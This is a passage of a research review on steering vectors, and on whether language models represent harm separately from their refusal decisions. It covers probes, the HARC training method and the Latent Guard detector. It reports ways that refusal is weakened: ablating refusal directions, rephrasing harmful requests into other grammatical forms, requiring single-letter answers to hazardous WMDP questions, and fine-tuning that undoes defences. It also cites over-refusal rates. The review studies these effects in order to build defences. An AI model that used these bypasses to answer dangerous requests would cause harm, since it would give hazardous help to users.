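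In steering, the labels come from the texts that the researcher chooses to contrast, so those texts define what "style" means. Sparse autoencoders decompose an activation into many learned features, relying on the assumption that only a few are active at a time instead of on labels. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train one on differences between pairs of activations to split a steering vector into components. Judge models then interpret and filter the components, partly because some may capture only noise or subtle changes of tone, but this could discard the tone components that a study of style needs.

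### Extracting a style vector

Steering works on an existing model, so there is no encoder to train. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) compute a steering vector at each layer by subtracting the mean activation for texts in other styles from the mean activation for texts in the target style. They tested steering at layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, for sentiment, six emotions and Shakespearean English.

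The effect of steering depended heavily on the prompt. Steering clearly changed the answers to requests for opinions or descriptions, such as describing a piece of artwork, because these left room for sentiment and emotion. It barely changed the answers to questions with one correct answer, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. Steering too strongly produced nonsense, such as an answer steered towards sadness that described a character as "sadly sadly sadly sadly".

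Steering also works better for some styles than others. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had 190 people rate the emotions in steered text from 0 to 7. The table gives the average rating for each target emotion and the number of labelled comments available for its vector.

| Target emotion | Labelled comments | Rating without steering | Rating at strongest steering |
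|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 881 | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 814 | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 19,440 | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 3,622 | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 5,682 | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 5,839 | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Fear and disgust had far fewer examples than surprise but steered best, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why steering failed for surprise. The text became less comprehensible as steering grew stronger, and Diallo and colleagues recommend less than half the maximum strength they tested. They used an "uncensored" variant of Llama-3 8B because it was easier to steer, so their results are weak evidence about a model with its normal refusal training.

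In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) use prompts instead of labelled texts to find style directions. They give a model the same 10,000 harmless instructions with and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that asks for a style, average the difference, and build the resulting direction into the model's weights. Across eight styles, including happy, concise, poetic and French, 95% of the edited Llama-3 8B's replies had the requested style, and the replies scored 7.13 out of 10 for quality. Using the system prompt instead did better, with 99% and 7.62. The direction may also represent more than style, because only one of the two conditions contains an instruction about how to write.

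Methods also differ in which token positions they use. Xu and Sheng use the last token of the prompt, whereas recent methods, such as the one in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), average over whole replies. Arditi and colleagues compute their refusal direction from the tokens just before the reply. A cosine between that direction and a style vector averaged over replies therefore compares different positions as well as different properties.

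### How content gets into the vector

Like a refusal direction, a style vector can pick up whatever else differs between the two sets of texts. Konen and colleagues asked their model about a typical family's day in 1980 while steering towards positive sentiment with a vector derived from restaurant reviews. The answer described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. If both the positive and the negative texts were restaurant reviews, the subject of food should have cancelled out unless, for example, happy customers wrote more about the food and unhappy ones more about the service.

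Steering can also change what a reply says, because the style itself implies certain content. When Konen and colleagues asked a model how to respond to a rude customer, steering towards joy produced an apology and an offer of help. Steering towards anger produced a reply that acknowledged the customer's frustration and then said "I cannot allow you to speak to me in this manner". The model answered the question both times, but a phrase list that includes "I cannot" would count the angry answer as a refusal.

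Paired rewrites are meant to prevent leakage by keeping the meaning fixed, but they work better for some aspects of style than for others. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite texts to change only one aspect, then had GPT-4.1 score how much each aspect had changed. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of vocabulary rewrites and 93.5% of tone rewrites, but in only 25.5% of structure rewrites. It is hard to reorganise an argument without also changing its wording and tone.

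The directions that Tran and colleagues estimated for different aspects all had clearly positive cosines with one another. After they removed the largest shared component, 60% of the pairs had negative cosines. They interpret the shared component as an author's overall style, but acknowledge that it may partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites. Each direction is calculated by subtracting a model's paraphrase from the same author's text, so any general difference between that author and the model would appear in all of them.

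The estimation method also affects how distinct two styles look. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) measured the average cosine between an empathetic and a formal direction in a small Llama model. It was 0.53 with the difference in means, 0.49 with logistic regression and 0.41 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The paper adopted PCA because it gave the lowest cosine, but a lower cosine doesn't show that the estimates are more accurate, since the two tones may really overlap.

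### An attempt to purify style vectors

One remedy is to keep the input fixed. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts what a user wrote with a model's neutral reply to the same input. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) go further by comparing two versions of one model on identical text. They train one LoRA, a small set of added weights, to push the model towards formal writing and another towards informal writing. For each text, they average activations over the generated tokens with and without the LoRA, then take the difference. This should largely cancel out the topic, although the two versions can still generate replies that differ in substance.

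They then use PCA to keep only the eight directions along which these differences vary most, on the theory that the texts share style but not content. Finally, they take the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the remaining vectors. Unusual texts affect it less than they affect an average.

GPT-4.1 rated the steered answers from 1 to 10. Formality scored 8.61 when Wang and colleagues steered towards formal writing and 2.22 when they steered away from it. An ordinary difference in means gave 6.83 and 2.30. Their method had a smaller advantage for conceptual complexity in Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 8.42 and 2.77 compared with 8.00 and 2.85 for the difference in means. Averaging over the reply mattered far more than the purification. When they used only the last token, answers steered to be complex scored 4.26 and those steered to be simple scored 4.73, so the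 vector no longer controlled complexity.

The purified vectors still changed more than the style they targeted. Answers steered to be complex scored 8.59 for scientific accuracy, and those steered to be simple scored 6.85. Steering towards either complexity or formality also increased the other. Wang and colleagues regard this as a natural association between the two styles, which is plausible, but leakage between the vectors could also explain the ratings. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) also reports overlap inside models, where activations related to style and to truthfulness are not close to orthogonal in some attention heads, the components that move information between token positions.

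### What carries over to refusal

In any model, failing to find a property is weaker evidence than finding it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model to sound casual, and a harmfulness probe trained beforehand stops working. The model may have lost the information, or it may now represent it along a different direction. Training a new probe on the changed model would help distinguish these cases, but even if that probe failed, the information might remain in a form it couldn't detect. Likewise, a probe that fails after linear erasure doesn't prove that the information is gone.

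The high rates of hidden information in style-transfer models may not carry over to chat models. The style-transfer encoders were trained to make an adversary's predictions uncertain while keeping enough information to reconstruct the sentence. Ordinary chat training includes no such adversary, so there is less reason to expect a chat model to encode harmfulness in a way that a probe would miss. The comparison would be closer if a developer trained a chat model against the probe itself.

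Another difference is that encoding a whole sentence in 136 numbers may force sentiment and topic to share dimensions. A chat model has thousands of numbers at every token, but it also has far more properties to represent, so we can't tell from the number of dimensions alone whether harm and tone overlap.

Correlations in the training data may matter in both settings. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder without an adversary on tweets in which race and sentiment were correlated. A new classifier, trained and tested on balanced data, recovered race from this encoder with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 64.5% without the correlation. The correlation changed what the encoder represented, whereas confounded prompts distort only a researcher's estimate of a direction. If nearly all the refusals in a chat model's safety training are formal and apologetic, the model could likewise learn to associate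 refusal with that register.

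## Probing evidence on harm judgments and refusal

If training ties refusal to a formal, apologetic register, a casual tone might change whether the model represents a request as harmful, or it might change only whether the model refuses. The difference matters to a developer who retrains a model's style, because a monitor that reads the harm judgment from the activations can still flag requests that the restyled model wrongly answers, but only if the judgment itself hasn't shifted. This distinction assumes that judging harm and deciding to refuse are separate inside a model, which researchers have tested directly.

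### Two token positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed part of the chat template, the formatting tokens that surround a user's message. Without the tokens that follow the instruction, models refused far fewer harmful requests, although the requests themselves were unchanged. Refusal therefore seems to form partly at those tokens. The researchers then compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction (the instruction position) and the last token of the whole prompt (the template position).

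At each position they computed the centres of two clusters, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. Harm and refusal coincide in both groups, so these clusters alone can't show which of the two properties separates them. The model's mistakes can. For each mistaken case, they checked which cluster its activation h was closer to, for example with the score

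s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of answered harmless)

| Type of mistake | Closer cluster at the instruction position | Closer cluster at the template position |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the instruction position cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the template position cluster by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions. The last instruction token was the only position where harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it accepted both clustered by harmfulness in every model.

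*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises a counterargument to its own interpretation in its online summary. The model may answer some harmful requests because it has misjudged them as harmless by the template position. That position would then also encode harm, but with errors, and the clusters would look the same.

A difference in means taken at the last token of the instruction may partly capture how harmful and harmless requests tend to end. The template always ends in the same token, but instructions end in different ones, such as a question mark, a full stop or a noun.

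Another result fits the table poorly. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) estimated a refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues. It reports that refused harmful requests separated cleanly from answered harmless ones along this direction, but that the harmless requests the model refused overlapped with those it answered. Zhao and colleagues' account predicts that the refused harmless requests should sit with the refused harmful ones. The results may disagree because *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* measured projection onto one direction, while Zhao and colleagues measured similarity to whole clusters.

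### The reply-inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the difference between mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the instruction position. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which comes from the template position, was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates don't distinguish the two.

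The reply-inversion test separates harm judgments from refusal by adding a question after the request. The question asks whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer therefore sounds agreeable when the request is harmful and sounds like a refusal when it is harmless.

In this test, "Certainly" means that a request is harmful and "No" means that it is harmless. For a request about making a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This example alone is weak evidence because the answer was "No" to begin with. A request about making a bomb is more informative. The unsteered model answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the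 answer to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly".

A natural explanation is that the harmfulness direction changes how harmful a request appears to the model, which uses that judgment differently for different tasks. More apparent harm makes the model more likely to refuse when asked to help, and to answer "Certainly" when asked to classify the request. The refusal direction acts closer to the reply and makes refusal wording more likely whatever the question.

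A reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens. Without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No". If the direction partly encodes the words of a refusal, a change of register could affect it without changing the harm judgment. But the direction must encode more than wording, because Arditi and colleagues found that ablating it also changed how harmful the replies were.

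### Harm judgments after fine-tuning, and Latent Guard

Fine-tuning gives further evidence that harm judgments and refusal can be separated. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions. The training reversed the models' behaviour but left their internal harm signal largely unchanged, so they still had information that could have supported a refusal. This finding does not show whether milder training on tone would also preserve the harm signal, because a dataset of casual replies changes different things from a dataset of harmful ones.

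Because of this stability, Zhao and colleagues proposed a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into at the instruction position. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a newer version of Meta's classifier. On adversarial prompts that use persuasion, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly with Qwen2's activations, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It was comparable or better on the other kinds of adversarial prompts, and it did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

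Later detectors use more of the network. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a detector that tracks the harm signal across layers. On adversarial prompts, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 100) of 98.4, compared with at most 96.9 for the guard models tested against it. Such results don't show how much of the available information about harm is used in the refusal decision.

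### How much the low cosines show

Several later studies also find small cosines between harm and refusal directions. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal is at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. Harmful and harmless inputs separated best at layer 9, while the refusal-related change kept growing, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds weak similarity between harm and refusal directions over whole conversations, with the harm directions more stable, and calls the representations partially distinct.

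Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extends the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released with open weights. The harmfulness direction, taken at the instruction position, separated harmful from harmless requests well and had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction further downstream. But the result depends heavily on position. When both directions came from the instruction position, the cosine was 0.977, which Reblitz-Richardson calls close to tautological because the two estimates used overlapping contrasts. Within the model's written reasoning it was 0.49. (The last two figures follow a rescaling that divides each dimension by its standard deviation.)

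A low cosine between directions estimated at different positions may partly reflect the positions, because even two estimates of the same property can have a low cosine. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated harm and refusal directions both in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the reply. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the prompt and reply versions of the harm direction had a cosine of 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. For refusal, the cosines were 0.10 and 0.30. Within the prompt, the cosine between harm and refusal was 0.05–0.17 through most of the network, so two different properties were not much further apart than two estimates of the same one. The prompt and reply positions are further apart than the instruction and template positions, so two estimates of the same property may be more similar when taken at the instruction and template positions.

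The choice of requests can also lower the cosine. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) first found a cosine of about 0.1, largely because the model refused some harmless requests that contained alarming words. The initial interpretation was that refusal depends on something other than harm, but when the experiment varied harm and alarming words independently, refusal depended mainly on harm.

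In OLMo models, the ability to represent harm seems to develop before most of the refusal direction. This order supports separation without relying on the angle between harm and refusal directions. The LessWrong post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harm directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished chat model modestly, although directions from after chat training steered it much better. Reblitz-Richardson studied refusal in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer, Ai2, released its training checkpoints, and found that the base model's nearest counterpart to a refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction. Chat training therefore seems to have built most of that direction.

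### What refusal depends on in different models

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the reply-inversion test. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter check that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same length. In that check, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe", so this replication provides causal evidence only for Qwen.

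A further experiment asked what information the refusal decision uses. It started from pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help handling them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the model's run on its partner and measured how far the refusal signal moved. Repeating this with only some directions copied gives a transfer share:

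R = (effect of copying only the chosen directions) / (effect of copying everything)

The chosen directions were either the harmfulness direction alone or a broader set capturing moral content, which was estimated from stories and everyday judgments. For comparison, the same procedure measured how much of the model's moral judgment depended on the broader set.

| Model | Refusal, harm direction only | Refusal, moral directions | Moral judgment, moral directions |
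|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In OLMo, moral content affected refusal no more than harm alone did, although it affected moral judgment a good deal. In Llama, refusal depended on moral content about as much as judgment did. The Qwen result is inconclusive because it is based on only 19 pairs. GPT-OSS has no comparable result, only a correlation between its refusal and harm directions. But its written reasoning clearly affects refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that described seven harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all of them.

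The contrast between OLMo and Llama is less firm than it appears in the table. In a related comparison on 42 pairs, the confidence interval for OLMo's gap between judgment and refusal includes zero. The table also gives OLMo's values at layer 16 but Llama's at layer 12. At layer 12, OLMo's shares were much closer together, at 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment. The harmfulness direction accounts for only about a third of the effect on refusal in OLMo. Some of the rest could come from wording, since even closely matched requests use different words.

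Directions with a low cosine can still interfere strongly, as they did in Llama. Its refusal and moral-judgment directions had a cosine of 0.08, the lowest of the three models with this measurement. Yet ablating the refusal direction cut its accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions left it at about 74.7%. OLMo and Qwen had cosines of 0.10 and 0.32, and ablating the refusal direction changed their accuracy no more than ablating random directions did. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low cosines as active separation, but activations at that position vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In ten dimensions, the cosines between unrelated directions have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so chance would often produce a value as low as 0.08.

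In OLMo, moral judgment appears to influence refusal, but not the reverse. Ablating the moral-judgment direction at one layer raised refusals from 62 to 74 of 100 harmful requests, while ablating the refusal direction left moral judgment almost unchanged. The method is crude, though. Ablating the refusal direction at that same layer raised refusals to 78 and changed 50 decisions, some to refusal and others to compliance.

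The same experiment included a persona direction, meant to capture the speaker's voice. Ablating it changed one decision in 100. This is early evidence that voice and refusal can be separate in OLMo, though it doesn't show whether adding a strong new persona would change refusals.

Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, but they state their conclusion about language models in general. Later results support part of that conclusion. Harm can be read from the activations of every model family in these studies, usually along a direction different from the refusal direction. But steering along the harm direction doesn't reliably change a model's judgment, and the information that refusal depends on seems to vary between models.

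Results may vary even between models pretrained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models with 1 billion parameters and compared how often each failed to refuse each of 3,212 adversarial prompts. The correlation was 0.984 for two copies of one pretrained model. It fell to 0.811 for two models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, only slightly above the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. These figures describe behaviour rather than directions, but they make it risky to attribute a difference between one Llama checkpoint and one OLMo checkpoint to the model family.

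### Training harm and refusal to move together

Chua and colleagues treat the separation of harm and refusal as a weakness, because if the two lie along different directions, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. They measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of successful adversarial prompts. One kind lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal high, another did the reverse, and a third lowered both. Once the model began its reply, the harm signal was usually high, even where it had been low in the prompt. A model that refused whenever its harm signal was high in either the prompt or the reply should therefore be harder to jailbreak.

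The prompts that lowered only the harm signal don't fit this argument well, because the refusal signal stayed high and the model answered anyway. A high refusal signal at the end of the prompt is therefore not enough to produce a refusal.

Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), fine-tunes a LoRA with a loss on both signals. For a harmful request it is

L = max(0, m − cos(h₁, v_harm)) + max(0, m − cos(h₂, v_ref))

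where h₁ and h₂ are the activations at the instruction and template positions, and m is the cosine that each should reach. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive cosine with either direction. The same terms apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two further terms keep replies to harmless requests close to the original model's and train the model to write refusals to harmful ones.

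The loss L does not link the two directions, so a model can bring it to zero by expressing both strongly on harmful requests, even if they stay orthogonal. Chua and colleagues re-estimated the directions after training and found that the cosine similarity between them had risen in the trained layers. However, the gain in safety could come from stronger signals rather than from the link between the directions.

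The gain is large. The table shows the average harmful-compliance rate across four kinds of adversarial prompts, the over-refusal rate on XSTest (a set of harmless requests that sound harmful), and the average score on five capability benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same data as HARC.

| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
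| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

Some of HARC's advantage on over-refusal may come from the term that keeps harmless replies close to the original, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked. HARC helped least with the kind of adversarial prompt that had lowered both signals. On those prompts, harmful compliance fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that the method amplifies an existing harm signal and can't create one. Further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the method's effect.

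HARC might also make refusal depend more on one way of speaking. Its training refusals are stock apologies, and its reply-side refusal direction comes from contrasting refusals with harmful answers. That direction, which the model is trained to express on every harmful request, therefore probably includes the wording of refusals as well as the decision to refuse. None of the benchmarks measures tone, so the effect on style is unknown.

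## Matched-prompt evidence on wording and register

Most of the directions in the previous section came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so they could partly measure topic, vocabulary or sentence form, as in the toy example of correlated features. Matched prompts test this by changing one property and keeping the others fixed.

### How much wording alone can explain

Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes on activations from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to distinguish harmful prompts in public datasets from ordinary prompts in datasets such as Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases without access to the model, was 84–100% accurate, and above 95% on most pairs of datasets. High accuracy on such data therefore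 doesn't show that a probe detects harm rather than wording.

The probes did far worse on new datasets. Those trained on ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions, recognised only 0.4–15.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, where random guessing would have found half. This is probably because AdvBench, like most of Alpaca, consists of commands. A probe that had learned to treat commands as harmless would misclassify nearly all of AdvBench.

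Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the sentence frame, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The correct label for every altered prompt is "harmless". The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. For the last column, GPT-4o also paraphrased the altered prompts to change their frame.

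| Model | Original test set | Harmless words, same frame | Harmless words, new frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three-quarters of the harmless prompts as harmful when the frame stayed the same. Some of this effect may come from odd phrasing in the prompts. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resembled the original words, and one example in its instructions turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Paraphrasing would have both changed the frame and repaired such phrases.

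The training data also included no harmless prompts in harmful frames, so training didn't require the probes to distinguish harmful content from harmful framing. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether ordinary harmful and harmless prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time. They didn't ask about the altered prompts, which would have been a fairer comparison. The probe result is a good reason to distrust probes trained on unmatched prompts, but it doesn't show that models fail to represent harm.

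### An experiment that crossed content with register

An informal experiment on nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, tried to measure how much of a refusal direction reflects register. It used 20 sets of four sentences, each containing a harmful command, a harmful statement, a neutral command and a neutral statement. In one set, the harmful command was about hacking into a hospital database and the neutral one was about querying a library database.

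The experiment projected all 80 sentences onto one direction and calculated partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, for each factor:

partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(error))

SS(factor) is the variation in the projections due to the factor, and SS(error) is the variation left unexplained by both factors and their interaction. The average across models was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. Register had a significant effect in all nine models, and content did in five. In 77% of the quadruplets, the neutral version projected higher than the harmful one, whereas a measure of harm should give the reverse. The write-up concluded that the direction tracks how closely a text resembles a typical instruction, and that ablating a refusal direction mostly removes a model's ability to tell commands from statements.

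The numbers don't support that conclusion, because this was a different kind of direction from the one Arditi and colleagues ablate. It came from 15 pairs of stock phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful and harmless requests. Refusals and acceptances necessarily differ in wording, so a direction built from them is bound to respond to wording. It also ranked 100 harmful requests in nearly the same order in every model, including base models that hardly ever refuse, so it can't be specific to refusal. The experiment never steered or ablated the direction, so there is no evidence that it controls refusal in any of these models.

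The method also averaged activations over every token of a sentence, which favoured register. In "Write a tutorial on how to make a candle", only the last of the nine words names the product. The model reads from left to right, so the activations at the first eight words can't depend on it. If each word is one token, replacing "candle" moves the average by only a ninth of the change at that position, whereas turning the command into a statement changes the activations at almost every position.

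A follow-up built a new direction from the 20 pairs of harmful and neutral commands, which share a register. Content still scored only 0.006, against 0.613 for register. But the new direction was the first principal component of the differences within pairs, and PCA normally starts by subtracting the average. The average of these differences is the difference in means, the vector most likely to capture harm. If the analysis followed that convention, it removed this shared difference and kept only what varied between pairs, such as topic.

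The experiment's 100 harmful requests came from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark written entirely as commands. A refusal rate on such a benchmark can't show whether the model is responding to the harm alone or to harm phrased as a command, and this limitation doesn't depend on any direction.

### Reading the signal just before the reply

*Which Words a Model Fears* describes a crossed experiment that avoids most of these problems. In it, 24 harm-related words, and a neutral word of matching length for each, were appended to 96 prompts, and activations were compared at the last tokens before the reply. In Qwen3.5-4B, 30% of the squared length of the shift between harm-related and neutral words was common to all prompts and words, and 15% was specific to the word. At the appended word, however, 70–88% of the difference was specific to the word and barely predicted refusal. Averaging activations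 over a sentence therefore includes positions where the effects of harmful words have little in common.

The common component predicted changes in refusal for new prompts and new words (rank correlation 0.65), and steering along it changed refusal in all eight models. Register can't explain this component, because each pair of texts differed only in the last word.

Appending one unrelated harm word to each of 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points. The models may have treated the word as part of the request's content rather than reacting to vocabulary alone. On harmless prompts, the ten words that had shifted refusal most raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by 37 points relative to neutral words, and 98.6% of the refusals addressed the added word as part of the request.

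Adding a word that names a writing style had the opposite effect. On harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B had refused, it cut refusals by 30 points relative to adding a neutral word, and the model answered in the style named. So asking for a particular register can change over-refusal, at least in this model.

### Command form as one input to refusal

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sentence form by rewriting the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, and 100 harmless requests that resemble them, in eight grammatical forms. They counted a harmful request as answered if any of ten attempts produced a harmful answer. By this measure, harmful-compliance rates varied with grammatical form in all 16 models, by 15 to 71 percentage points.

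A harm probe trained only on commands was about 70% accurate on all eight forms. This suggests that form affects refusal more than it affects the harm judgment, which fits the separation Zhao and colleagues found. But the probe is weak, since guessing would score 50%, and the harm signal could shift somewhat between forms without clearly changing the probe's accuracy.

To find out how a request's form affects refusal, Klerings and colleagues searched the sparse autoencoder latents of Gemma-2-2B. They kept latents that were more active on commands than on other sentences in a separate corpus and that would raise the refusal signal if strengthened. One of these, at layer 5, had been automatically labeled as describing imperative verbs. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request it had answered when the request was not phrased as a command, while strengthening random latents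 by the same amount did so for 18%. It also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones and that it had previously answered. When the latent was weakened on 100 harmful commands, the model answered 23, but only eight of those answers were harmful.

The 100% figure probably overstates the role of grammar. Klerings and colleagues chose latents that raise the refusal signal and then tuned the steering strength to raise it, so a large effect was likely whatever the latents represent. A stricter comparison would use latents that influence refusal as much but have no connection to sentence form. Klerings and colleagues found latents with similar effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the labels for those latents contain the word "instructions", which could refer to a user asking for something to be done rather than to the grammar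 of the request.

Command form isn't enough to cause refusal. Three models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands, but 10–35% of the harmless look-alikes and 90–99% of the harmful requests, all phrased as commands. Command form seems to strengthen the response to a request that already looks harmful. If refusal directions mostly separated commands from statements, as the informal experiment concluded, the models should have refused many more everyday commands.

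The dependence on form may come from training data. In the post-training datasets of three open model families, 59–87% of prompts ended in a command and the rest in a question. Klerings and colleagues trained one copy of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on safety examples written only as commands and another on examples in varied forms. For the form with the highest harmful-compliance rate, varied training reduced the rate from 85% to 8%. For commands, the rate rose from 0% to 23%, perhaps because the varied set contained fewer commands. These are single, small training runs, but they are good evidence that a model can learn to make refusal depend on how a request is phrased, and that different training examples can weaken that dependence.

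### Matching the topic and changing the language

Matching prompts before estimating a direction can also reduce the confound. *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* used 1,000 generated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and most of the same wording. One pair contrasted triggering someone's food allergy with cooking safely for them. In that model, the matched pairs gave much the same results as unrelated harmful and harmless prompts, so differences in topic seem to have added little to the usual estimate.

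Ablating directions derived from matched prompt pairs raised compliance scores on harmful requests to about 80–96% in four of seven small models, but only to 15–39% in the other three, where refusal may involve more than one direction. The paired prompts still differ in words such as "cause" and "safely", so they control for topic but not for harm-related vocabulary.

Translation changes the vocabulary too. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating the English refusal direction raised harmful compliance in every language. Ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised it to around 90% or more in the other languages where the models normally refuse. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B cut harmful compliance to zero in most languages. Directions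 from different languages were nearly parallel.

A direction that encoded particular English words or phrasings should not transfer to Thai, so the transfer is strong evidence against an account based on surface wording. It is much weaker evidence against an account based on a more abstract sense of register, because most of the harmful prompts were still commands after translation, and a model may represent a command, or the start of a formal apology, in much the same way in every language.

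Yoruba was an exception. Without intervention, three models complied with 57–83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with less than 10% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced its compliance rate in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues also measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. The score was 0.31–0.50 in English and 0.20–0.32 in the other four languages they compared. They attribute weaker refusal outside English to this poorer separation. That explanation is incomplete, because Llama-3.1-8B separated the prompts better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22) but refused far less often in Yoruba.

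### Requiring a single-letter answer

An instruction about the format of a reply can affect whether a model refuses, even when the question stays the same. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tests this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It compares how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B respond to the multiple-choice questions and to open-ended versions with the answer options removed. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they often refused in open-ended form.

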